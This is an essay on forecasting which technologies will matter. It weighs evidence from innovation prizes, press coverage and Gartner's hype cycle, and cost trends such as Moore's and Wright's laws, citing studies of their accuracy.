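Finding products that patents miss is useful only if those products are good. In 1981 Carpenter and colleagues tested the quality of the 1969 and 1970 winners by comparing 100 patents linked to the awards with a random sample of patents of the same age. The award-linked patents had significantly more citations. Fontana and colleagues repeated the test with 535 patents linked to the winners from 1977 to 2004, matching each with about ten random patents granted in the same year and technology class.

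| Citations received | Award-linked patents (535) | Matched patents (5,331) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Median | 7 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Highest | 137 | 329 |

The award-linked patents had 52% more citations on average, so the judges were clearly not choosing at random. But the two groups overlap a great deal. The gap between the averages is less than a third of either group's standard deviation, and the most cited patent of all had no award (although there were ten times as many patents without one). A patent with 12 citations could easily belong to either group.

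Factors other than the judges' skill may explain some of the gap. Every winning product was already on the market or ready for licensing, whereas many of the matched patents presumably cover inventions that nobody sold. A fairer comparison would use patents on products that entered the competition and lost. The award may also have drawn attention to the winners, which would have added some citations.

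This evidence is also partly circular. In an earlier article, *Schumpeterian patterns of innovation and the sources of breakthrough inventions*, Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues (2012) describe Carpenter's result as important support for using citations to measure a patent's quality. In 2013 they used the same kind of result as support for the awards. Agreement between two imperfect measures is a reason to trust both a little more, but it can't show which is right when they disagree. Nine in ten winners have no patent, so there are no patent citations to compare for them.

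Other evidence relies less on citations. Brunt and colleagues, whose work Fontana and colleagues summarize, studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave to inventions between 1839 and 1939. Owners were more likely to renew patents on winning inventions. Renewal costs money, so this suggests that they thought these patents were worth more. Reichensperger's (2018) doctoral dissertation on the R&D 100 Awards used both citations and a survey of winning inventors. It also found that patented winners were more valuable than patents in the same technology class that had no award, though inventors may overrate an invention that has just won them a prize.

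### Learning from the Queen's Award

Judges can only assess a few hundred products a year, but researchers can use the judges' choices to train a model that covers many more. Capponi, Martinelli and Nuvolari did this in *Breakthrough innovations and where to find them* (2022) with the Queen's Award for Innovation, a British honor for companies. Applicants must describe their innovation in detail and show that it has been a commercial success for two to five years, with evidence such as earnings growth, profitability and market share. Technical assessors screen the applications before a panel of judges considers them. The committee that originally ran the award decided against a fixed number of winners each year, so the judges don't have to fill places in a weak year.

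The researchers tested how well five standard patent indicators separated the patents behind prize-winning innovations from other patents. They chose between models with a method that weighs false alarms against missed winners. The best model classed 17,176 of 138,467 American patents from 1976 to 2013 as breakthroughs.

The advantage of this approach is that the model learns from proven sales, because no innovation could win the award without them.

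But 17,176 is about one patent in eight, a far looser definition of a breakthrough than the list of historic patents that Mariani and colleagues used. The patents in this group are better described as resembling those behind successful British products. The training data are also noisy, since a successful company that never applied for the award counts as a non-winner. And because the model works only from patents, it lacks the main advantage of a prize, which is that judges can reward a breakthrough that nobody patented.

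### From publication to the Nobel Prize

A prize's usefulness to forecasters depends heavily on its timing, and the judges of the earliest awards have the least evidence.

| Award | When it comes | What the judges can already see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conference best-paper award | When the paper appears | The paper and its reviewers' opinions |
| R&D 100 Award | The year after the product becomes available | Its performance against rival products |
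| Queen's Award for Innovation | After two to five years of commercial success | Earnings, profitability and market share |
| Nobel Prize or Turing Award | Often decades after the work | Years of citations and practical use |

Best-paper awards offer the longest lead time. A conference's reviewers choose the winners before other researchers have had much chance to cite them, so any ability to predict impact has to come from reading the paper. These awards matter most in computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. A fair test compares the winners with other papers accepted at the same conference, which match them in field, year and venue. Even then, the award itself may cause some of any later difference in citations by drawing readers to the winning paper.

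Product awards can also come later in a technology's development than they seem to, because the R&D 100 judges honor a particular product, which may be an improved version of something that already exists. Bank customers in London were using cash dispensers in 1967, six years before the cash machine won its award.

The most famous prizes come much later. In 1973 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn set out to let computers on different networks communicate, and their solution, TCP/IP, became the basis of the internet. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, Cerf and Kahn received the Turing Award for it only in 2005. The internet's importance was already obvious by then, so the award was no help in predicting it.

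Only three of the 99 prestigious prizes listed by Agarwal and colleagues target researchers early in their careers, even though the paper counts any time limit on eligibility, including a focus on recent work. Relative to their size, physics, the life sciences and mathematics also receive many of the listed prizes, while computer science and engineering receive few. A computing technology may therefore lack a major prize only because its field has few.

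In *Resting on Their Laureates?*, Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues (2023) also asked whether early citations could have picked out the work that later won the Nobel Prize. They compared 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with 176 winners of the Lasker Awards, the next most prestigious American prizes in medical research. They matched each Nobel winner with Lasker winners in the same field who were born within ten years of them, and compared their papers at the same stage of their careers.

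Papers that the Nobel winners had published 20 years before their prize eventually received about 150 more citations each than the matched Lasker winners' papers. This gap grew by only about seven citations in the first five years after publication and about 20 in the next five, and most of it built up after the Nobel Prize. So citations barely distinguished this work from other excellent research when it was new.

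That counts against early citations, but it is weak evidence of the Nobel committee's foresight. The committee chose some 20 years later, when it could see what had become of the work, and the prize itself probably caused some of the citations that followed. The comparison is also very demanding, because the Lasker winners were outstanding scientists too. Early citations could still be good at separating both groups from ordinary researchers.

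One prize can also be a good predictor of another. More than half of the winners of the Lasker award for basic medical research went on to win a Nobel Prize, which is a very high rate for such a rare event. The two juries look at much the same evidence, though, so this may only show that they agree with each other.

### Predicting prizes from citations

Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, has tried to predict Nobel Prizes since 2002. Each September it names "Citation Laureates", researchers whose work it considers to be of Nobel standard in medicine, physics, chemistry or economics. Clarivate (2025) reported in October that 89 of the 465 people named so far, or about 19%, had won a Nobel Prize. The number of winners was still 89 in September 2026, shortly before that year's prizes, when Clarivate named another 22 people, according to Research Information's *Clarivate names 22 Citation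 Laureates for 2026* (2026).

The 19% understates how good the choices are, because many of the people on the list could still win. Six researchers on the list won in 2025, after an average wait of 11 years. The waits ranged from four years for the economic historian Joel Mokyr to 15 years for the chemists Susumu Kitagawa and Omar Yaghi. But the Nobel Prizes go only to living people, so some of those named in the early years will never win.

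Recall is also fairly high for a list that averages about 20 new names a year. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize, so the four prizes had at most 288 winners between 2002 and 2025. Clarivate had therefore named at least 30% of the winners in advance.

Citations alone did not produce this hit rate. Clarivate starts with papers that have more than 2,000 citations, which are fewer than 0.02% of the roughly 67 million articles and conference papers it has indexed since 1970. That is up to about 13,000 papers. Its analysts then choose a few researchers from this group, using their own judgment as well as the data. The hit rate therefore reflects citations and expert judgment combined, and it would presumably be much lower for a forecaster who took every paper with more than 2,000 citations.

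The Lasker award's hit rate isn't fairly comparable with Clarivate's, though it looks much better. The Lasker covers only medical research, and many of its winners have had longer to win a Nobel Prize. A fair comparison would use people named in the same field and the same years.

More importantly, predicting a Nobel Prize is different from predicting a technology's impact. Clarivate's 2026 list includes Daniel Drucker, Jens Juul Holst and Svetlana Mojsov, whose discoveries helped make GLP-1 drugs possible. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs widely for diabetes and obesity when Clarivate made its choice. Even if all three win the Nobel Prize, Clarivate's prediction will have come too late to help anyone predict whether the drugs would matter.

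Some researchers use prizes as the outcome to predict instead of as a predictor. *Making Our Own Luck*, an essay on forecasting breakthroughs in biomedicine, describes a project that sorted about 18 million papers into roughly 50,000 topics. A few of those topics had won a major prize such as a Nobel or a Lasker, and the researchers studied how these had developed before they won, looking for others that were developing the same way. This is a sensible use of late prizes, because the judges had the benefit of hindsight. But a system trained this way learns to predict what juries will honor, so it will inherit any biases they have, such as neglecting certain fields.

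### Do prizes only certify what people already know?

Critics of prizes can argue that judges wait until a technology has proved itself and then announce what everyone in the field already knows. This is mostly true of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. By the time a committee has enough evidence to be confident, a forecaster usually has it too.

The objection is weaker for the Queen's Award, even though its judges insist on proven sales. Companies rarely publish the earnings of a single product, so the award makes some private information public. Two to five years of sales is also early in the life of many technologies. If the forecaster's horizon is 15 years, an innovation that wins after three years of growth still has most of its impact ahead of it. But a product can sell well for a few years and then disappear, and the judges have no special way of predicting that.

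The R&D 100 Awards come before there is much of a sales record, so their judges can't simply be certifying commercial success. They do see performance figures, which entrants have to supply. A skeptic could say that a forecaster would do just as well with those figures alone. The jury's defenders can reply that somebody has to decide which figures matter. A new alloy may be harder than its rivals but too expensive or too brittle to use, and an experienced engineer will notice this more reliably than a formula will.

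The published studies can't settle this argument because they cover only the winners. To find out whether the jury's choices predict later success better than performance figures alone, researchers would need the performance tables of all the entrants. They could then check whether winners did better in later years than losers with equally good figures. The magazine's files would be the obvious place to start.

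Until someone does this, the case for early prizes rests mainly on two findings. Patented winners have about 50% more citations than comparable patents, and most winners have no patent, so patent citation counts miss them. These findings justify looking at field-specific awards when a technology is new, particularly in industries that rely on secrecy, but they are not enough to estimate how much an award should raise a forecaster's confidence.

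Forecasters should also be careful about combining prizes with press coverage, because the two signals are not independent. Agarwal and colleagues measured a prize's prestige partly by how often the news mentions it, and found that the prizes experts rate most highly also tend to attract the most public attention (the correlation between expert ratings and Wikipedia page views was 0.68). A technology that wins a prestigious prize will therefore usually get press coverage because of the prize.

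## The case for media attention

A newspaper can report on a technology the day after its inventors first show it. Citations take years to build up, and prize juries need something finished to judge, so press coverage is often the only one of the three signals available in a technology's first months.

Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, give a theoretical version of this argument. Companies often forecast sales with an S-shaped adoption curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The curve assumes that new buyers learn from earlier ones, so it predicts little or nothing before the first sale. But people form expectations about a technology long before then and act on them. Shi and Herniman cite Alkemade and Suurs, who studied several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. They suggest that expected performance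 drives early decisions more than current performance does, because so little can be measured at that stage.

Press coverage collects these expectations. Investors tell reporters why they put money in, companies announce launch dates, and researchers say how soon they expect to solve the remaining problems. On this view, an article count is a rough and very cheap poll of people who know more than the forecaster. It can also cover technologies that have no patent, paper or prize.

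The trouble is that most of the people in this poll gain from optimism. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a 2019 essay by the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk, lists them: start-ups, venture capitalists, consultants who sell advice on the next disruption, and university press offices that imply a product is close when the researchers know it is decades away. Websites that live on page views then pass the optimism on. In 2001 the National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk put the market for its most hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, at far less than $5 billion. (This comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast covered the whole field.)

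Forecasters can also go wrong by being suspicious of hype. Funk's essay also listed solar cells and electric vehicles among the technologies that people expected too much of, and sales of both have since grown enormously. A forecaster who doubted them because of enthusiastic coverage would have been badly wrong.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known attempt to forecast from media attention is the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about blockchain, traces it to a graph in a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted the graph.

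*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), the company's own guide, plots a technology's visibility against its maturity and divides the curve into five phases. The first is the technology trigger, an event such as a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that gets the technology into the news. There is usually nothing to buy yet, only laboratory prototypes. Coverage then climbs as journalists speculate about how the technology will change business and society. The first products are expensive and hard to use. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected the chips to eventually cost about $5.

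At the peak of inflated expectations, many small vendors enter the market to profit from the publicity, while most companies are still only looking at the technology. Customers then find faults in the first products, reporters write about failed trials, and the technology enters the trough of disillusionment. Many vendors merge or close. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology at this point, but the surviving vendors keep improving their products.

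On the slope of enlightenment, companies learn from experience what the technology is good for, and vendors release second- and third-generation products. The plateau of productivity begins when about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology, after which adoption grows quickly. Coverage mostly disappears once a technology is fully mature.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by agreeing on its hype and maturity. They rely mainly on hype at first, because they know little else, and more on performance and adoption later. An early position on the chart therefore mostly repeats the press coverage, so a forecaster who counts both is counting the same evidence twice.

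The curve predicts that enthusiasm for a technology will collapse after its peak, and that the technology will then recover and spread. Linden and Fenn expected the collapse for most technologies because people react to novelty in the same way whatever the technology is. Only the second prediction is about eventual impact, and they attribute the recovery mainly to better performance and growing adoption, not to press coverage. They advised companies neither to buy a technology because it is being hyped nor to ignore one because it has disappointed people. Later marketing went further. According to the review *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn's book with her colleague Mark Raskino claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry.

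The second prediction is hard to disprove because Gartner's estimates of recovery time vary so much. In 2003 Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for the fastest technologies, five to eight for normal ones and up to two decades for the slowest. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) says that the whole cycle often takes three to five years, while Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. On the longest of these estimates, a technology that has been disappointing for 15 years may still recover on schedule.

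Gartner did allow for exceptions. The 2003 guide describes "phoenix" technologies, which keep swinging between enthusiasm and disappointment, and "extinct" ones, which a competitor overtakes before they reach the plateau. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few users. Video on demand was a ghost in 2003, and streaming services later made it part of everyday life, so Gartner was right to warn companies against writing off a disappointing technology. But the guide does not explain how to tell which ghosts will come back.

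### What happened to the technologies on the charts

In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies, having found no useful review by anyone else. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), which reprints the opening of his article, describes the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, has since become so common that people rarely remark on it. Emergent computing has disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready but took decades longer to mature.

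Icon Ventures says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of the article, reports that many technologies died, others progressed without attention, and major technologies went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. Gerard gives smartphones as an example of the last group. They appeared on the 2006 chart already on the slope of enlightenment, apparently without ever being at the peak. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", and that people think otherwise because they remember the technologies that succeeded.

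But a technology that vanishes from the charts has not always failed. Linden and Fenn explain that some technologies become features of other products and that others split or merge. For example, machine learning and statistical regression combined into data mining in the 1990s. Someone who searches only for the original name would count some of these technologies as failures. Keywords cause the same problem for citation counts.

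*The Economist* extended Mullany's work in August 2024. It estimated that only about a fifth of the technologies go through the whole cycle, from first excitement through disappointment to wide use. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, about six in ten never recover.

If four in ten of the technologies in the trough recover, and those make up a fifth of the total, then only about half of all the technologies ever entered the trough. The hype cycle is therefore a poor description of the typical technology, and it is especially misleading for anyone who expects a technology that has just crashed to recover.

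A recovery rate of 40% is still very high for new technologies, most of which fail. Much of that is probably because Gartner's analysts had already judged these technologies worth putting on a chart. To learn what the hype itself adds, a researcher would need to compare them with similar technologies that got little coverage, and the charts leave most of those out.

Other counts are less reliable. Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, says that 31% of technologies at the peak reach mainstream use, after seven or more years on average, but gives no method. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) disagrees, citing a study of 151 technologies as evidence that most pass through all five phases before they gain wide acceptance. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, analyzed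 Gartner's own charts from 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology goes on the curve, so the charts can't provide independent evidence that technologies follow it. Ten years is also too short for the slower technologies to pass through every phase.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's hype cycle charts for the energy and utility industry from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared the charts with the number of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model so that each technology's position on the charts could be measured. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in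 Gartner's own technology databases and also found inconsistencies.

Steinert worked on both of these studies, so they are not fully independent, but others have reached similar conclusions. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and found flaws in Gartner's method and in how it gathers information, along with some benefits. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the pattern of hype varied a lot.

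There is better evidence that hype exists, meaning that attention to a technology often rises and then falls. Alkemade and Suurs found signs of this pattern in expectations for all three of the Dutch biofuels they studied. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found roughly similar curves in research on organic light-emitting diodes, though it says that others had little success verifying Gartner's cycle. Shi and Herniman point out that most academic work only tests whether the pattern exists. That leaves open whether a technology that gets more attention is more likely to succeed.

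### Seven waves of alternative car fuels

A study of American press coverage by Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, comes closer to answering that question. They searched the *New York Times* from 1980 to 2013 for articles about alternatives to the gasoline car and kept 963 after removing short and irrelevant pieces. Five trained readers marked every statement about a technology's benefits or drawbacks as positive or negative. Melton and colleagues defined hype as a period when the number of articles was rising and a growing share of the statements were positive. The readers agreed only fairly well after correction for chance, so the article counts are more reliable than the measure of tone.

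Coverage grew from an average of two articles a year in the early 1980s to 80 a year from 2008 to 2013, and it moved from one fuel to the next in waves. The table gives Melton and colleagues' judgment, based on claims in the press, of how strongly government and industry promoted each fuel, along with their verdict and the fuel's share of new American car and light-truck sales in 2013. It leaves out a possible second hydrogen wave that was just beginning.

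| Fuel | Years of the wave | Government hype | Industry hype | Verdict and sales share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methanol | 1988–1989 | High | Low | Failure, 0.0% |
| Natural gas | 1989–1993 | Low | Low | Failure, 0.5% |
| Plug-in electric | 1993–1995 | Low | Low | Failure, 0.5% |
| Hydrogen | 1999–2008 | High | High | Failure, 0.0% |
| Hybrid electric | 2003–2010 | Low | Low | Growing, 2.9% |
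| Biofuel | 2004–2008 | High | High | Mixed, 12.2% |
| Plug-in electric again | From 2008 | High | High | Limited, 0.7% (2014) |

None of the seven waves had seriously threatened gasoline by 2013. The 12.2% for biofuels overstates their use, because it counts cars that can run on ethanol, and most owners filled those cars with ordinary gasoline. Hybrids did best among the other six, with little promotion from government or industry.

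In the first electric wave, coverage rose from about one article a year in the 1980s to 25 in 1994, and the newspaper wrote that "the electric-car future is not far off". General Motors then built barely 1,000 of its EV-1 electric cars, and later recalled and scrapped most of them.

The hydrogen wave is worse for the idea that the press gives early warning. In 1999, DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors promised to have hydrogen cars on sale by 2004, and carmakers showed an average of 15 prototypes a year between 1999 and 2003. The balance of positive statements in the newspaper grew most between 2004 and 2007, when the promised date had arrived and the number of prototypes was past its peak. A forecaster could have seen the excitement earlier by counting prototypes, and found a reason to doubt it by checking the companies' deadline.

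Hydrogen also shows why heavy promotion and slow progress can go together. Melton and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies and officials have especially strong reasons to raise expectations when a technology needs new infrastructure, such as hydrogen filling stations, because nobody will build the infrastructure without confidence that others will follow. Linden and Fenn list dependence on new infrastructure as a trait of slow technologies, and give fuel cells as an example. They also list a science-fiction fascination that far exceeds what the technology can do. If they are right, some of the features that attract coverage also delay adoption.

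The study can't show that coverage is a bad sign in general, though, because Melton and colleagues chose seven fuel technologies that people had taken seriously and had no group of neglected fuels to compare them with. They also found that coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* followed similar trends. This makes the counts more trustworthy, but it also means a forecaster learns little from adding a second newspaper, since both papers were probably reporting the same announcements.

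The verdicts also depend on when the study ended. Melton and colleagues said in 2016 that it was too early to judge the second electric wave, and electric cars have since become a mass-market product. The newspaper's optimism in 1994 looks foolish after 15 years but much better after 30, because it correctly predicted the outcome but expected it far too soon.

### Lists of breakthroughs

Newspapers write about thousands of technologies, and Gartner can move or drop a technology every year. An editors' list is a fairer test of attention, because the editors commit themselves to a few names in print, before the outcome is known, and the failures stay on the record. MIT Technology Review has published its list of ten breakthrough technologies almost every year since 2001. (A list of this kind is partly an expert judgment, so it has something in common with a prize.)

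Funk scored the 40 technologies that the magazine picked between 2001 and 2005. Only four had reached markets of more than $10 billion, and the lists omitted smartphones and cloud computing.

Whether a precision of 10% is poor depends on the base rate. Suppose that one in 200 of the research projects the editors could have chosen leads to a market of that size. The prior odds are then 1 to 199, the odds for a technology on the list are 4 to 36, and the likelihood ratio is about 22, which would make the list a strong signal. If the base rate is one in 20 instead, the ratio is only about 2. Funk's count shows that most picks did not become big businesses, but we can't tell from it whether the editors did better than chance, because nobody knows which base rate is closer to the truth.

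Market size is also a narrow measure of impact. It suits an investor interested in private value, but it misses most of the benefit of a research tool, a cheap medical test or free software. The editors were choosing breakthroughs, some of which matter mainly to other scientists. A $10 billion threshold also counts a $9 billion market as a failure. A fair test of the magazine would score each pick against the kind of impact the editors expected of it.

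Funk also scored the picks before some had had time to succeed. Even the oldest had had fewer than 20 years to grow, and Linden and Fenn allow the slowest technologies two decades just to reach the mainstream. Natural language processing, the technology behind today's chatbots, was on the 2001 list and took about 20 years to become a mass product. More time could raise the share of picks that succeed, but it wouldn't add the technologies the lists left out, such as smartphones and cloud computing, which were already enormous businesses when Funk counted.

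These omissions are the more serious criticism. Smartphones never reached the peak on Gartner's charts either, so two records of expert attention missed one of the most important products of the period, possibly because smartphones combined existing technologies such as mobile phones, touch screens and wireless data. A magazine looking for laboratory breakthroughs could easily overlook such a product.

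In January 2026, after 250 picks, the magazine published an article on its own flops, such as social TV and the DNA app store. According to MIT's *Flipping Flops*, Fábio Duarte based the article on a course he teaches at MIT with James Scott, and it discusses why some of the breakthroughs failed and how to turn those failures around. Because the article covers only failures, it can't show how often the lists are wrong. Counting the successes and failures among all 250 picks under one fixed rule would be far more informative, and enough time has passed to judge the older lists.

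Social TV, from the 2010 list, shows how media attention can identify the right trend but the wrong form of it. A year earlier, according to Comms Business' *Gartner's 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies*, Gartner had placed internet TV at the peak of its cycle, with the streaming service Hulu as an example. Both choices reflected television's move online, but viewers wanted internet TV rather than social TV.

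### What attention is worth at each stage

A lack of press coverage is weak evidence about the eventual impact of a new technology. Linden and Fenn acknowledge that the fastest technologies, such as text messaging and instant messaging, reach wide use without much publicity and skip both the peak and the trough of the hype cycle. These technologies are simple to use and run on existing networks, so nobody needs to promote them. A forecaster should therefore lower the odds only slightly for a technology that gets no coverage, and not rule it out.

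The first articles about a technology are probably a weak positive sign, because most new ideas get no coverage and an article at least shows that somebody outside the laboratory took an interest. Shi and Herniman cite research suggesting that early adopters follow technical publications, while later ones follow the mainstream press. A technology that engineers are discussing in a trade journal may therefore be a better prospect than one that a general newspaper has covered from a press release, although none of the studies above tested this directly.

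Heavy coverage at the peak is still some evidence, though weak, that a technology will matter, but it is also a warning that its impact may take longer than expected. The 2009 peak also included cloud computing and e-books, which both went on to succeed. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) placed machine learning at the peak in 2016, with blockchain close behind. But the peak often comes too late to give forecasters much advance notice. By 2009 Amazon had been renting out computing power for three years, so forecasters learned little from the peak that early cloud customers didn't already know. Heavy coverage is a stronger warning for investors, who may be paying a price that assumes success within a few years. Linden and Fenn suggest that venture capitalists who bought in early may want to sell at the peak.

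The hype cycle is least reliable when coverage turns negative. *The Economist* estimates that a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover, and the shape of the curve doesn't show which will happen. Gerard complains that promoters of failing blockchain projects use the cycle to argue that success must follow, just when they have no evidence for it. Fosdick's original article offered a better test. He wrote that a technology that has got past its hype will have some users who can say from real experience that "it works, because it worked for us."

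## The case for measured performance and cost

Citations, prizes and press coverage all record what people think of a technology. Researchers and patent lawyers decide what to cite, juries decide what to honor, and editors decide what to print. The rival view is that forecasters should look at what the technology does and what it costs, year by year. (The contrast is a little unfair to patent citations, since a company that builds on an earlier patent has spent money on its opinion.)

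Energy prices show why forecasting from measured cost is attractive. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. The price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to 82 cents in 2013. A forecaster could have seen these differences in the price records decades ago without reading any articles about solar power.

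Jeffrey Funk, who scored MIT Technology Review's lists of breakthroughs, argues in Scientific American's *The Downside of Tech Hype* (2019) that engineers and policymakers should discuss a technology's cost and performance, the trade-offs between them, and how fast they are changing, because few technologies improve enough to sell. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), he suggested that monitoring such improvements might predict breakthroughs better than the magazine had. His examples include integrated circuits, which improved rapidly for decades and made computers better. But these are famous successes, so hindsight bias in choosing examples is a problem here too. A fair test requires making forecasts from early data and then checking them.

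### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most of these tests use one of two formulas. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law states that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost in year t = B × e^(−mt)

Here B is the cost at the start and m is the rate at which it falls. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time:

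cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience.

Suppose the cost of a device falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Then 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is about 0.32. If the device costs $100 at 1,000 units, it will cost $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000, and about $11 after ten doublings, at just over a million units. Each further 20% drop requires as many new units as all previous production.

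How many years this takes depends on how fast production grows. If the total doubles every three years, the cost falls about 7% a year, and Moore's law with m = 0.074 gives the same forecasts. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws always give the same forecasts when cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, with w = m/g. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate changes, as in the last column below, where production starts to double every year.

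| Years from now | Moore's law | Wright's law, production doubling every three years | Wright's law, production doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $80 | $80 | $51 |
| 6 | $64 | $64 | $26 |
| 9 | $51 | $51 | $13 |

A government that subsidizes production can expect to bring costs down faster if Wright's law is right, but not if Moore's is. But to use Wright's law, forecasters first have to predict production, which depends on how many people adopt the technology, and that is often what they want to know.

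### How well the trends forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of yearly cost and production data on each of 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. One formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts.

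Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost three after 20. The square root of the typical error, measured in base-10 logarithms, was about 0.17 at the start and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. For a 20-year forecast of $10, the typical error gives a range of about $3.60 to $28, and the actual figure could fall outside it.

Farmer and Lafond went further and worked out how uncertain each forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

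log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If K is the typical size of a shock, and a forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, the forecast τ years ahead has an error with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

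The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. For a 20-year forecast, the total in the brackets is 100 when the forecaster estimates the drift from five past changes, and about 32 when there are 33 past changes to use.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for forecast errors on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of costs. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for that, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well.

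For solar modules, they estimated a drift of about −10% a year and a K of 0.15. This implies a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.14, and roughly a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013. This range is too wide to help much in setting a budget, but it shows how uncertain the forecast is, and none of the studies of prizes or press coverage offers anything comparable.

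The tests probably overstate the method's accuracy, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and gasoline, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to drop. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, which excludes anything that failed early. Farmer and Lafond also found signs that progress was slower than the trend predicted for forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

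Using both laws doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that when one forecast is too high, the other usually is too. Trends can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that launch costs follow Wright's law closely but have fallen faster with experience since about 2010, so extending the earlier trend would have overestimated later costs.

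### Trends against expert forecasts

Trend forecasts can be useful without being very accurate, as long as they are better than expert forecasts. Jing Meng and colleagues compared the two for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took past expert forecasts, made their own with Moore's and Wright's laws from the same starting dates, and checked both against costs in 2019.

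The trend models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, the models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods underestimated progress in five of the six. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts, since they compared only a few related technologies over ten years at most.

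Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at the models that inform global climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law was far closer than any of the teams' projections.

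This was not simply a contest between opinion and data, however. Many of the climate models use Wright's law themselves, but their builders add limits on how fast a technology can spread and floors below which its cost can't fall. Solar costs have repeatedly gone through those floors. So the modellers had the right trend and overrode it, for what must have seemed like sensible reasons. (They also don't intend their projections as forecasts, although policymakers may well read them that way.)

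Batteries are a similar case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

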